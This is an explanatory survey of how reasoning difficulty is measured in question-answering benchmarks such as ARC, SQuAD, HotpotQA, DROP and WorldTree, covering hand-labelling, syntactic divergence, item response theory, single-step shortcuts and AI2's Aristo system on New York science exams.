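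The Easy Set must also contain a fair number of questions that one solver got right by luck. If neither solver had useful evidence about a four-option question and each picked at random, both would be wrong 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the time, so 44% of such questions would end up in the Easy Set. The true figure may be quite different, because the real solvers don't choose at random and probably tend to make the same mistakes.

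The gap between the two sets also depends on the system being tested. DGEM scored 32 points higher on the Easy Set than on the Challenge Set, but TableILP, which does not search sentences, scored only 9 points higher. In their alignment paper, Yadav and colleagues list a neural network that used no retrieved text. It scored 34.3% on the Easy Set and 33.9% on the Challenge Set, even though it had half as many Challenge questions to train on. The filter therefore mainly separates questions that a sentence search can answer from questions that it can't.

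A system could also beat chance without chaining facts together. The alignment method of Yadav and colleagues pairs each word of the question and the option with the most similar word in a retrieved sentence, then adds up the similarities, giving rare words more weight. On the Challenge Set, it scores each option by its single best sentence. The method scored 28.8% with older word vectors that ignore context, 32.8% with vectors from BERT, and 34.1% with a mixture of vectors. Even the best of these scores is poor, since a system that could answer only about 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would do as well.

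Whether a question needs several steps can depend on what the search returns. Boratko and colleagues give the example of a question about how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. If the search finds a sentence saying that trees change solar energy into chemical energy, the reader only has to match it to the right option. If the sentence is about plants instead, the reader also needs the fact that trees are plants, which makes the question multi-step. The annotators put only 19 of the 192 questions mainly in the multi-step category, but they disagreed so often about the type of reasoning that the exact number is unreliable.

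The Challenge Set is therefore a worse measure of reasoning than its name suggests, but its questions may still need more than a better search engine. *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018) introduced a more direct test, OpenBookQA, a set of 5,957 science questions. For each question, a crowdworker was given a science fact, such as that metal conducts heat, and thought of an everyday fact to combine with it, such as that steel is made of metal. The resulting question asks which of four things would let the most heat through, and the answer is a steel spoon. Much as in ARC, a retrieval solver and a word-association solver both had to fail on each question, but at least four out of five other crowdworkers also had to answer it correctly.

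People scored about 92% on these questions. When Mihaylov and colleagues gave a neural network both facts for each question, it scored 76%. The network did not have to search for the facts, so some of the 16-point gap must come from the difficulty of combining them. Some also comes from the everyday facts that the crowdworkers wrote down, which were often incomplete or only loosely related to the question.

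For a stronger network, the search was the more common obstacle. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) examined 30 questions from ARC and the Regents exams that a later AI2 system got wrong. In 57% of them, the search had found no sentence that supported the right answer. The network chose a wrong answer despite good support for the right one in only four. One of the questions asks for a difference between an eagle and a pelican, and the answer is how they catch food. No sentence in the collection compares the two birds, so a system would have to look up each one and compare them itself.

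## How reasoning complexity is measured across datasets

AI2 chose ARC's Challenge questions because two programs got them wrong, which doesn't establish how much reasoning the questions need. Several groups have tried to measure the reasoning more directly. Some labelled by hand what each question required, some computed a score from the text, and others wrote questions meant to need several steps and then tested whether they did. Item response theory, a statistical method, estimates how hard a question is from who gets it right.

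### Labelling questions by hand

Rajpurkar and colleagues took four questions from each of the 48 articles in SQuAD's development set, 192 in all, and labeled each one by comparing it with the text that answers it. A question could get more than one label.

| Label | Share | Question | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentence structure | 64.1% | What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty? | A list of current faculty that includes "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington" |
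| Synonyms | 33.3% | What is the Rankine cycle sometimes called? | "Referred to" in place of "called" |
| Several sentences | 13.6% | What collection does the V&A Theatre & Performance galleries hold? | A sentence about the galleries, then one beginning "They hold" |
| World knowledge | 9.1% | Which governing bodies have veto power? | The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union |
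| Ambiguous | 6.1% | What is the main goal of criminal punishment? | Crime control as "a major goal" |

Most of these labels describe how much the question's wording differs from the text's. Even the label for reasoning across several sentences covers some very small steps. For example, to answer the question about the V&A, a London museum, a reader only has to see that "They" refers to the galleries.

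At least four other groups have labelled SQuAD questions, and they put the share that need more than one sentence of the passage to answer at 8% to about 23%.

| Group | Questions | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min, Zhong and colleagues | 49 | 8% | Sentences a person would need to see |
| Miller and colleagues | 192 | 8.9% | Reasoning over several sentences |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues | 192 | 13.6% | Combining sentences, or following a pronoun |
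| Trischler and colleagues | 1,000 | 20.5% | Combining sentences, or inferring something unstated |
| Sugawara and colleagues | 45 | 17.4% and 22.7% in two samples | Combining sentences or clauses |

Chance could account for some of these differences, but the counting methods in the last column probably account for more. Sugawara and colleagues, for instance, treated a subordinate clause as a separate sentence, which raises the count. The groups still agree that most SQuAD questions need only one sentence.

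### One scheme for twelve tests

Since definitions differ so much, having the same people label several tests should help. Sugawara and colleagues did this with 60 questions from each of 12 tests. Their two tricks, guessing from the first words and picking the most similar sentence, worked on half of the questions and failed on the other half. The person labelling knew the right answer but not which half a question came from or what the computer had answered.

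The labeller first set aside any question that was ambiguous, that the passage did not answer, or that had only one possible answer of the right type. The labeller then assigned each remaining question one main skill: matching words, recognizing a paraphrase, using outside knowledge, understanding the text as a whole, or doing mathematics or logic. The labeller also recorded whether the question needed more than one sentence or clause. The table gives the results for six tests. WikiHop is a set of questions about linked Wikipedia articles.

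| | Not answerable from the passage (of 60) | Questions labelled for skills | Several sentences, questions the tricks reached | Several sentences, the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0 | 45 | 22.7% | 17.4% |
| MCTest | 0 | 60 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| RACE | 0 | 59 | 58.6% | 76.7% |
| WikiHop | 23 | 24 | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| ARC Easy Set | 10 | 49 | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| ARC Challenge Set | 24 | 34 | 0% | 10.5% |

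RACE and MCTest score well above SQuAD on reasoning complexity, as expected, since RACE comes from school exams and MCTest's writers had to draw on several sentences. But the ARC Challenge Set scores below SQuAD, which is odd because AI2 designed it to require reasoning.

ARC has no passages, so Sugawara and colleagues supplied one from textbooks for each question and judged the question against it. The passage did not answer 24 of the 60 Challenge questions. Questions whose facts were spread over several books probably ended up in that group, leaving mostly questions that a single passage could answer. This partly explains why only two of the 34 remaining Challenge questions needed several sentences, compared with nine of 45 for SQuAD, though these counts are also small.

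A question's reasoning label depends on the text used to answer it. Boratko's question about giant redwoods, for example, takes one or two steps according to which text the search returns.

### How far annotators agree

When Clark and colleagues released ARC, they labelled 100 Challenge questions using eight types of knowledge and nine types of reasoning. They gave an example of each type and warned that the group sizes were approximate, because judging a question's main difficulty is subjective.

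Boratko and colleagues objected that this scheme had no clear definitions and no check on label quality. They wrote definitions, dropped one type of knowledge, and had ten people label 192 Challenge questions, with at least three people labeling each question. So that annotators would all have the same source in mind, they told them to assume "an ideal knowledge source" when choosing the type of knowledge. For the type of reasoning, annotators were to think of a competent student with access to Wikipedia. A question counted as multi-step if explaining it to a ten-year-old would take at least two separate facts.

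Their measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators chose the same label 50% of the time and would agree 25% of the time by chance, kappa would be (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 0.33.

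Boratko and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.342 for agreement between annotators on types of knowledge, which they considered good, and −0.683 for types of reasoning. The second value must be wrong, at least under the standard formula, because the lowest possible kappa with n annotators is −1 ÷ (n − 1), or −0.5 with three. The raw counts, which are more reliable, show that all of a question's annotators agreed on its main type of knowledge for 64 of the 192 questions, and on its main type of reasoning for only 27.

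Annotators agreed especially rarely on the multi-step label. At least one person used it on 45 questions, a majority agreed on it for six, and no question got it from everyone. This is partly because of the instructions, which let annotators give several labels in order of importance but put any other type of reasoning ahead of multi-step reasoning and simple matching. A question comparing the Sun with a red star may well need two facts, but its first label should be "comparison". The 19 questions that ended up mainly in the multi-step group are therefore partly those left over after the other types were assigned.

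People agree much more on answers than on the reasoning behind them. In DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, annotators who answered the same questions had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. This makes sense because two people can reach the same answer by different reasoning, or describe the same reasoning differently.

Hand labels can show rough differences, such as that RACE requires combining sentences more often than SQuAD. They are too unstable to show that the share of questions needing reasoning is, say, 5 percentage points higher in one test than in another, particularly when different people labelled each test.

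### Comparing sentence structures

A computed measure at least gives the same number every time. Rajpurkar and colleagues built one for SQuAD called syntactic divergence, which measures how differently a question and its answer sentence are put together. It works in four steps:

1. Software draws the grammatical links between the words of the question, and does the same for the sentence that contains the answer.
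2. The program finds a word that occurs in both, called an anchor.
3. In the question, it records the grammatical links on the way from the anchor to the question word, such as "who". In the sentence, it records the links from the anchor to the answer.
4. It counts how many links it would have to delete or insert to turn one path into the other. It repeats this for every anchor and keeps the lowest count.

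For "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?", the answer sentence is "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak." With "Wittenberg" as the anchor, the two paths are:

- Question: Wittenberg → (place attached to the verb) → went → (subject) → Who
- Sentence: Wittenberg → (place attached to the verb) → thronged → (subject) → Students

The measure ignores the words and looks only at the links. The links are identical, so the divergence is 0.

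In an invented example, the question is "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" and the sentence is "Shakespeare is the author of *Hamlet*." The only word they share is "Hamlet", which is the object of the verb in the question and depends on the noun "author" in the sentence. The path from "Hamlet" to the subject therefore differs in its first link, while the second link, to the subject itself, is the same in both. Turning one path into the other takes one deletion and one insertion, so the divergence is 2. The SQuAD question about the impact of the high school education movement on skilled workers has a divergence of 6.

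The F1 of the Stanford group's model fell as syntactic divergence rose, while people's scores stayed about the same. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that how steeply a system's score falls could show whether it is learning to generalize in the right way. That seems reasonable, because differences in grammar shouldn't matter much to a reader who understands both the question and the sentence that answers it.

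Syntactic divergence ignores vocabulary, so it doesn't reflect that a reader must know that authors write things to answer the *Hamlet* question. Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that a question with low divergence can still be hard if other phrases in the passage fit its structure equally well. The measure also compares the question with a single sentence that contains the answer, so it can't describe reasoning across sentences or be applied to questions without a passage, as in ARC.

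### Counting the facts in an explanation

For science questions, researchers have instead counted the facts needed to explain the answer. In *WorldTree*, Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) wrote explanations for 1,680 exam questions for grades 3 to 5, from the same family of exams as ARC. They started with 2,201 questions but left out about a fifth, mostly because these involved kinds of knowledge, such as spatial or mathematical, that did not fit their format.

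Each explanation is a set of simple sentences drawn from a shared store of 4,950 facts. Every sentence must share a word with the question, the answer or another sentence in the explanation, so that a program can follow the links. Explanations average 6.3 sentences, and *Ranking Facts for Explaining Answers to Elementary Science Questions* (2021) reports a range of 1 to 21. In a later, larger version of the collection, described in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021), explanations average six sentences and range from 1 to 16.

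The number of facts in an explanation depends on the reader the writer has in mind, so six facts doesn't necessarily mean a lot of reasoning for a nine-year-old. Jansen and colleagues show this with a question about which characteristic (thick bark) would best help a tree survive the heat of a forest fire.

| Reader | What the explanation has to add | Total facts |
|---|---|---|
| Science teacher | Bark is a protective covering | 1 |
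| Fourth-grade student | Thicker objects resist damage better | 2 |
| Five-year-old | What protecting means, that fire harms trees, what thickness is, that a tree is a living thing | 6 |
| Someone starting from first principles | Protecting a living thing helps it survive | 7 |

The same question can need one fact or seven, depending on how detailed the explanation is. Jansen and colleagues aimed between the last two levels of detail because they wanted material for training computer programs, which may lack the knowledge that a small child has.

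The format also adds sentences. One question asks what happens as the kinetic energy of water molecules increases, and the answer is that liquid water becomes water vapor. The explanation has seven sentences, about four of which make the argument. Two state the scientific ideas, about temperature and boiling, and two connect these ideas to water. Another gives a background fact that is not strictly necessary, and the last two, such as "To add means to increase", only link the wording of the others.

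Jansen and colleagues did not calculate agreement between writers, since an answer can have many correct explanations. Instead, each explanation went through four rounds of checking, and writers could reuse parts of earlier ones. Each writer needed about 60 hours of training. An earlier collection of 432 explanations averaged four facts per question, and the increase to six in the newer collection could easily be due to a difference in the level of detail.

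Counts like these are still useful within one collection, because the same people wrote all the explanations to the same standard. They also show how difficult the task was for automatic systems in 2018. According to Jansen and colleagues, most programs then could combine only about two facts before making false connections, such as linking a sentence about Apple computers to a question about fruit.

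### Building questions to need several steps

Dataset builders can try to write questions that take a known number of steps. WikiHop and HotpotQA both start from pairs or chains of linked Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require operations on the contents of one paragraph.

**WikiHop.** *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2017) describes a program that generates questions from Wikidata, a database of facts connected to Wikipedia. For example, Wikidata lists India as the country of the Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, so the program hides "India" and asks for the country.

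1. It drops the question if the article about the gardens states the answer.
2. It starts from that article and follows links to other articles, in chains of up to three.
3. It collects the right answer and other answers of the same type that it meets on the way, in this case other countries.
4. It gives the system the opening paragraphs of all the articles it visited, in random order.

The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The one on Mumbai places the city in India, while the one on the Arabian Sea lists India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. A system should connect the gardens to Mumbai and Mumbai to India.

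Welbl and colleagues then found serious shortcuts in the data. The right answer to many country questions was the United States, so they left out articles about the United States and limited how often any answer could occur. The presence of some articles also predicted the answer. If the article on London was in the collection, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom, whatever the question. A program that exploited such pairings could have scored 74.6%, far more than the 54.5% the best real system scored on the final test. Removing the affected questions cut the training set from about 528,000 questions to 44,000.

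Clark and colleagues, citing Welbl's own analysis, report that about 44% of answerable WikiHop questions need only one step. They add that the intended inference is usually just replacing a city with its country. Sugawara and colleagues found that BiDAF did almost as well on WikiHop when it was given only the first word of the query, such as "country".

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) used people to write its questions so that they would be more varied. Workers saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one of which linked to the other, and had to write a question that needed both. In one example, one paragraph describes the American rock band Mother Love Bone, whose singer Andrew Wood died days before the scheduled release of its album "Apple". The other describes an album by Malfunkshun, Wood's earlier band. The question asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love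 Bone member who died shortly before "Apple" came out, without naming him. Yang and colleagues call Wood the bridge entity because a reader has to identify him to get from one paragraph to the other.

About a quarter of the time, workers saw two items of the same kind instead and wrote a question comparing them. Yang and colleagues encouraged questions like "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" rather than "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", which can be answered from only one of the paragraphs.

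Workers wrote HotpotQA's 112,779 questions, each based on two paragraphs. Each question comes with those paragraphs and eight distractors, which a search engine found using the question. Yang and colleagues classified 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand and judged that 92 needed several facts, six needed only one of the paragraphs, and two had no answer.

In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) based each question on a single paragraph but asked workers to write questions that involve counting, sorting, comparing or arithmetic. They picked passages full of numbers, such as summaries of American football games. While a worker typed, BiDAF tried to answer the question, and the worker could submit it only if BiDAF failed. This produced 96,567 questions for about $60,000.

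Dua and colleagues labelled 350 questions by the operations they need. Some need more than one.

| Operation | Share | Question | Answer | BiDAF's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 28.8% | How many more dollars did the painting sell for than the estimate? | 4,300,000 | $16.3 million |
| Selection | 19.4% | Who helped produce the musical, Ivan Boyd or Don Mueller? | Don Mueller | Baker |
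| Comparison | 18.2% | Where did Charles travel to first, Castile or Barcelona? | Castile | Aragon |
| Counting | 16.5% | Which kicker kicked the most field goals? | John Kasay | Matt Prater |
| Other | 6.8% | What does AFR stand for? | Annual Financial Report | one of the Big Four audit firm |

They also marked the parts of the passage that a reader needs. A question requires 2.18 separate stretches of text on average, about 26 words apart, and a fifth of the questions require three or more. This measure is more concrete than a label such as "multi-step" because the labeller has to point to the evidence. But it doesn't measure the work a reader does after finding the text. For example, subtracting $12 million from $16.3 million requires the same two stretches as choosing the larger amount.

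When DROP came out, the best existing system had an F1 of 32.7, and Dua and colleagues' own system, which could add, subtract and count, had 47.0. Expert readers scored 96.4. But the question about AFR involves no arithmetic, and the passage spells out the name. It was included because BiDAF got it wrong. This kind of filter selects whatever questions one program gets wrong, as AI2's did for ARC.

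### Testing whether one step is enough

HotpotQA's 92% figure is based on its creators' own judgment. Withholding part of the evidence and seeing whether anyone can still answer is a more convincing check.

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a BERT model on HotpotQA by giving it each question's ten paragraphs separately, so it could not combine them. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph with the lowest score. The model reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could use all the paragraphs together.

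People could also answer most bridge-entity questions without one of the two paragraphs meant to be necessary. On 200 such questions, graduate students had an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs, and another group had 82.1 with one of the two missing.

One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese reserve was set up to protect. A reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the former name there without reading about the reserve.

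Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by what made one step enough:

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs several steps | 27% | In what city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? |
| Distractors too weak | 35% | What government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? |
| Part of the question is enough | 26% | Which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
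| Only ever needed one step | 8% | When did Poison release the album "Shut Up, Make Love"? |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4% | |

Only one of the ten paragraphs mentions an actress with a government post, so a reader can answer the question without finding out who played Corliss Archer. In the Kaiser Ventures question, the company has only one founder, so the rest of the description isn't needed to answer it.

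Yang and colleagues found 92% of HotpotQA questions to be multi-step, while Min and colleagues found 27%. Their samples differed, since Yang's also contained comparison questions, and so did their criteria. Yang and colleagues considered what the intended route to the answer involves, while Min and colleagues considered whether the given paragraphs allow a shorter one. The shorter route matters more for judging what a high score means, because training a system only to give right answers does not favor the longer one. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a conclusion about HotpotQA similar to that of Min and colleagues, using a model that handled sentences separately.

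Comparison questions were harder to answer from a single paragraph. The one-paragraph model had an F1 of 54.5 on those that clearly needed two facts, such as which of two writers was born first. Guessing would score about the same, since most of these questions have two possible answers.

The obvious fix is to choose better distractors. Min and colleagues had their model pick, from 50 candidate paragraphs, the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. Its F1 fell from 67.1 to 46.8. Retraining it with such distractors brought F1 back up to 60.1, which suggests that it had learned other one-step cues. Making systems search all of Wikipedia lowers the score much further, to 38.4, mostly because the search often misses the necessary paragraphs. The question about the reserve, for example, doesn't contain the word "bonobo". When the researchers added the two right paragraphs to 500 others,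 F1 rose to 53.1, so even hundreds of distractors did not force the model to combine facts.

Ho and colleagues describe other checks of this type. One keeps both necessary facts but prevents a model from connecting them. The researchers who devised it concluded that systems had made little progress on multi-step reasoning. Another breaks a question into its parts. For the bonobo question, that would mean asking separately which animal the reserve protects and what that animal's former name is. Systems often got the whole question right but a part of it wrong, which is hard to explain if they had worked through the parts.

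Groups still build multi-step tests, and language models now write many of the questions. *DocHop-QA* (2025) selects some 20,000 pairs of documents from about two million scientific articles, then uses a pipeline to generate questions for each pair and find the answers. Its survey of similar tests includes NovelHopQA, with 3,800 questions written by models, and two sets that models and people wrote together. These tests are far smaller than HotpotQA. Experience with HotpotQA suggests that pairing related documents is not enough to make questions multi-step, and that builders of any such set need to check whether the questions can be answered from one document alone.

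### Estimating difficulty from who gets what right

Item response theory takes no interest in the content of a question. Psychologists developed it for human exams, and it needs only a table showing which test-takers got which questions right. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5.

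Take three invented questions and three models:

| | Weak model (θ = −1) | Middling model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A: a = 2, b = 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Question B: a = 0.5, b = 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Question C: a = 2, b = 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Questions A and B are equally difficult, but A separates the models much better. C is as discriminating as A, but it is too hard to provide much information about the two weaker models.

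If 100 models of ability 0 try a question with a = 1 and 27 get it right, rearranging the formula gives the question's difficulty as b = θ − ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) ÷ a = 0 − ln(0.27 ÷ 0.73), or about 1.0. In practice nobody knows the abilities in advance, so software estimates abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by searching for the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

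The formula also yields a measure of how much a question reveals about a test-taker of a given ability, called Fisher information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

For the middling model, question A gives 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0 and question B gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, so one question like A counts as much as 16 like B.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests 24 language models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 kinds of task in formal logic. It estimates the models' abilities from the results and uses Fisher information to calculate how well each kind of task separates models within a chosen range of ability.

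The two-parameter formula doesn't fit multiple-choice questions, because even a very weak model gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. A common fix is a third parameter for guessing, which would raise the weak model's chance on question A from 0.12 to 0.34. The estimates also require test-takers of differing ability. If every model fails a question, researchers can tell only that its difficulty is above all their abilities. That would have been a problem for much of ARC's Challenge Set in 2018, when no system did significantly better than guessing.

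### Why a hard question may need little reasoning

Item response theory assigns each question a single difficulty value, b, which doesn't show why the question is hard. A question about the date of a minor treaty requires one fact, which few models may have learned. A question about which property of a mineral people can see requires a short chain of facts that every model has probably encountered in training. If the same models answer both correctly, the two questions get the same b. A question with a wrong answer key can also look extremely difficult, but its discrimination will often be near zero or negative because strong models are at least as likely as weak ones to be marked wrong.

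Yang and colleagues trained a model on most of the questions in HotpotQA, and it answered 60% of the multi-step ones correctly and with high confidence. They put the other multi-step questions into a harder group, which supplied the test questions. When they checked samples by hand, 93.3% of the easier questions needed several steps, compared with 92.0% of the harder ones. By that count, whether a question needed several steps had little to do with whether the model could answer it.

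The two groups did differ in question type. Questions that ask for something with two properties made up 32% of the easy group and 15% of the hard one. An example is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" Someone who finds the nickname can ignore the baseball team, so a question that appears to need two steps can be answered in one.

Sugawara and colleagues compared their hand labels with BiDAF's scores across the tests where they used it. As one would expect, the correlation was −0.29 for questions that needed outside knowledge and 0.27 for those that needed only word matching. For questions that needed several sentences it was −0.12, so this label accounted for less than 2% of the variation in scores. On the multiple-choice tests, where they used a different network, no reasoning label correlated significantly with the score.

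The ARC results are similar but weaker evidence. The three neural networks that Boratko and colleagues tested averaged 27% on the 19 questions labelled mainly as multi-step and 24% on all 192. Both scores are close to chance, and a system that is guessing will do equally badly on every type of question.

Difficulty for machines can also differ from difficulty for people. A change in sentence structure lowered the Stanford model's score but not people's. Nine-year-olds can answer questions whose WorldTree explanations contain six facts because they already know most of those facts. The hardest facts for a program may be ones that no child would think to mention.

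### Checking the steps

If neither the answer nor its difficulty reveals how a system got there, researchers can ask the system to write out its reasoning. ProofGrid requires a model to write, check or repair a proof in a small logical language whose rules fit in a short prompt. A program then checks every line. It tolerates small slips in notation and finds the first real error, so it can distinguish a bad plan from a good one carried out carelessly. The problems are purely abstract, so a model can recall little from training to solve them.

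Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step, then rejected the same step when given it alone. A test that scored only final answers would have missed this. They report that OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition for American high school students, was consistently in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid. They attribute such gaps to the knowledge and learned tricks that models can use on competition problems, though the unfamiliar notation may have contributed.

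This is the most direct measure of reasoning described here, but it applies the most narrowly. A program can check a proof because logic has exact rules for what follows from what. Nobody has written such rules for deciding whether competition for food sets off an animal's fight-or-flight response. The nearest equivalent for science questions is a WorldTree explanation, but two careful writers can explain the same answer in different numbers of steps and both be right.

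## How models came to pass the science exams

In 2016 the best AI system scored 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. Three years later Aristo, a system built at AI2, scored 91.6% on multiple-choice questions from New York State's eighth-grade exam. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC's Challenge Set, on which no system had done significantly better than guessing in 2018. Most of this progress came from networks pretrained on large amounts of text, like those that had reached human-level scores on SQuAD.

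### Aristo's eight solvers

AI2 began the Aristo project in 2014, and its first version scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade questions. The version that passed the eighth-grade exam combined eight programs, or solvers, that each answered every question independently. Clark and colleagues describe them:

- Three solvers measure how closely the words of an option are connected with those of the question. Two of these are the retrieval and word-association programs that AI2 had used to pick ARC's Challenge questions. The third, ACME, makes the connection through a list of 5,000 scientific terms.
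- TupleInference links the question to an option through short facts, and Multee judges whether several retrieved sentences together support an option.
- A specialist solver answers only questions about how more or less of one thing affects another. It draws on 50,000 statements, such as that sunscreen with a higher SPF protects skin for longer.
- AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa are pretrained language models that AI2 fine-tuned on exam questions.

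The two language models accounted for most of the system's performance on every set of questions, including ARC's Challenge Set. When AristoRoBERTa got a question wrong, the other seven solvers corrected the error only about 10% of the time.

### How a language model takes a multiple-choice exam

On SQuAD, BERT pointed to a span in the paragraph. An exam question has no paragraph to point to, so AI2 had the network score each option instead. One eighth-grade question asks what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts. The right option is that they move more rapidly, and one wrong option is that they gain mass. Aristo handles the question in four steps:

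1. It searches a text collection for sentences that might help.
2. It joins the retrieved sentences, the question and one option into a single input, with markers between the parts. Four options make four inputs.
3. The network processes each input. Aristo then reduces the vector for the marker at the start, which can carry information about the whole input, to a single number, the option's score.
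4. It turns the scores into probabilities, with the formula that BERT uses for start positions on SQuAD, and picks the most probable option.

If "move more rapidly" scored 3 and the other options scored 1, 0 and 0, the probabilities would be 81%, 11%, 4% and 4%. As in training for SQuAD, the penalty is −log(probability of the right option), which is 0.21 here.

The neural networks that AI2 tried on ARC in 2018 evaluated retrieved sentences one at a time. BERT receives them together, so it can in principle combine the fact that particles move faster at higher temperatures with the fact that iron melts when it gets hot. But it still scores each answer option separately, which makes it harder to answer questions that require comparing the options. When asked which of four objects would most likely float, Aristo chose a hard rubber ball over a table tennis ball because it had retrieved a sentence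 about a rubber ball that might float.

Aristo had only 4,035 exam questions to train on, which is few for a neural network. AI2 therefore fine-tuned BERT first on RACE, the much larger set of English exam questions from China. RACE does not focus on science, but training on it helps a model learn to choose between answers based on a text. AI2 then trained the network on science questions from OpenBookQA, ARC and the New York exams. AristoBERT combines three versions of BERT trained this way. AristoRoBERTa uses RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text than BERT, and combines one version trained on RACE with one that was not.

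### What the 91.6% covers

Aristo answered 109 of the 119 questions on the eighth-grade test correctly, or 91.6%, and with so few questions chance alone could move the score by about 5 points either way. It scored over 83% on 632 questions from New York's twelfth-grade exams. AI2 used the same system for every grade without adjusting it.

New York considers 65% enough to meet its standards and over 85% a distinction, though the overall mark also includes laboratory work. Aristo's 91.6% would be a distinction on that scale, but it was tested on only part of the exam. AI2 left out every question that had a diagram or asked for a written answer, which left about a quarter of the eighth-grade exam. Another quarter is multiple choice with diagrams, and nearly all the rest asks for written answers, mostly about diagrams. Aristo therefore answered about 23% of all the exam's questions correctly,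 if the omitted ones are counted as blank.

Within that quarter, the score holds up well. Clark and colleagues made three checks:

- They trained a version of AristoRoBERTa on the answer options alone, without the question or any retrieved sentences. It scored 38% overall, compared with 25% for guessing. The options therefore give something away, but not nearly enough to explain the result.
- They added four wrong options to each question, chosen because they fooled Aristo, and retrained the system on questions of this kind. Its scores fell by about 10% on average.
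- They ran Aristo on the exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project began and were not in its training questions. It averaged 92.8% on the fourth-grade exams and 93.3% on the eighth-grade ones.

The last check makes it unlikely that AI2 had tuned Aristo to the older exams over the years. It does not fully settle whether the system had seen the newer ones, because New York publishes its exams online and RoBERTa was trained on a large amount of web text.

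### Why Aristo still made mistakes

AristoRoBERTa got 248 of the 1,151 development questions wrong. These questions included ARC's as well as New York's, which is why the error rate is higher than on the eighth-grade exam. In the 30 errors that Clark and colleagues examined, failed searches were the most common cause, but there were three others:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieved sentence supported the right answer | 17 (57%) | What is one difference between an eagle and a pelican? |
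| The answer depends on the question itself, not on outside facts | 8 (27%) | Which statement is an opinion? |
| Good support for the right answer, but a wrong choice | 4 (13%) | Which unit is best for distances to other solar systems? |
| Good support for a wrong answer | 1 (3%) | Which object will most likely float? |

Most questions in the second group describe a situation. In one, a student grows samples of a fungus with equal amounts of agar and light but gives each a different amount of garlic, and the test-taker must identify the independent variable. The answer is the amount of garlic, but Aristo chose the amount of growth. It could not have found the answer in a textbook, because the experiment was invented for the exam.

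If the third group makes up 13% of all 248 errors, Aristo had the right sentence and still chose the wrong answer on about 33 of the 1,151 questions, though a sample of 30 errors is too small to estimate the share precisely. In one of these errors, Aristo had found a sentence saying that people often measure distances to the stars in light-years, but it chose astronomical units, which are for distances within the solar system.

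### Exams leave out what everyone knows

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection in papers from 2014 and 2016. Examiners write for people, so they have no reason to test what people find trivial, such as simple counting, the order of events in time, or whether a situation is obviously impossible. A machine that passes a science exam may therefore be unable to do these things.

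Clark and colleagues tested some of these skills directly, without giving Aristo any training on the tests:

| Skill | What Aristo had to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Read short descriptions of four people and pick the one who is not tall | 94% |
| Conjunction | Pick the person who has two properties, such as big and blue | 98% |
| Conjunction | The same with five properties | 80% |
| Polarity | Answer a question, then change the answer when the question changes from "negative" to "positive" effects | 67.1% |
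| Factuality | Judge whether an event took place, for example if someone regretted it | 66.5% |
| Counting | Work out how many objects a person is holding | 6% |

The polarity score is better than it looks, because Aristo had to get both versions of a question right, and a guesser would do this only 25% of the time. The negation score probably overstates how well Aristo handles negation, because a program wrote all 10,000 questions from a template, and their sentences are much simpler than those in an exam.

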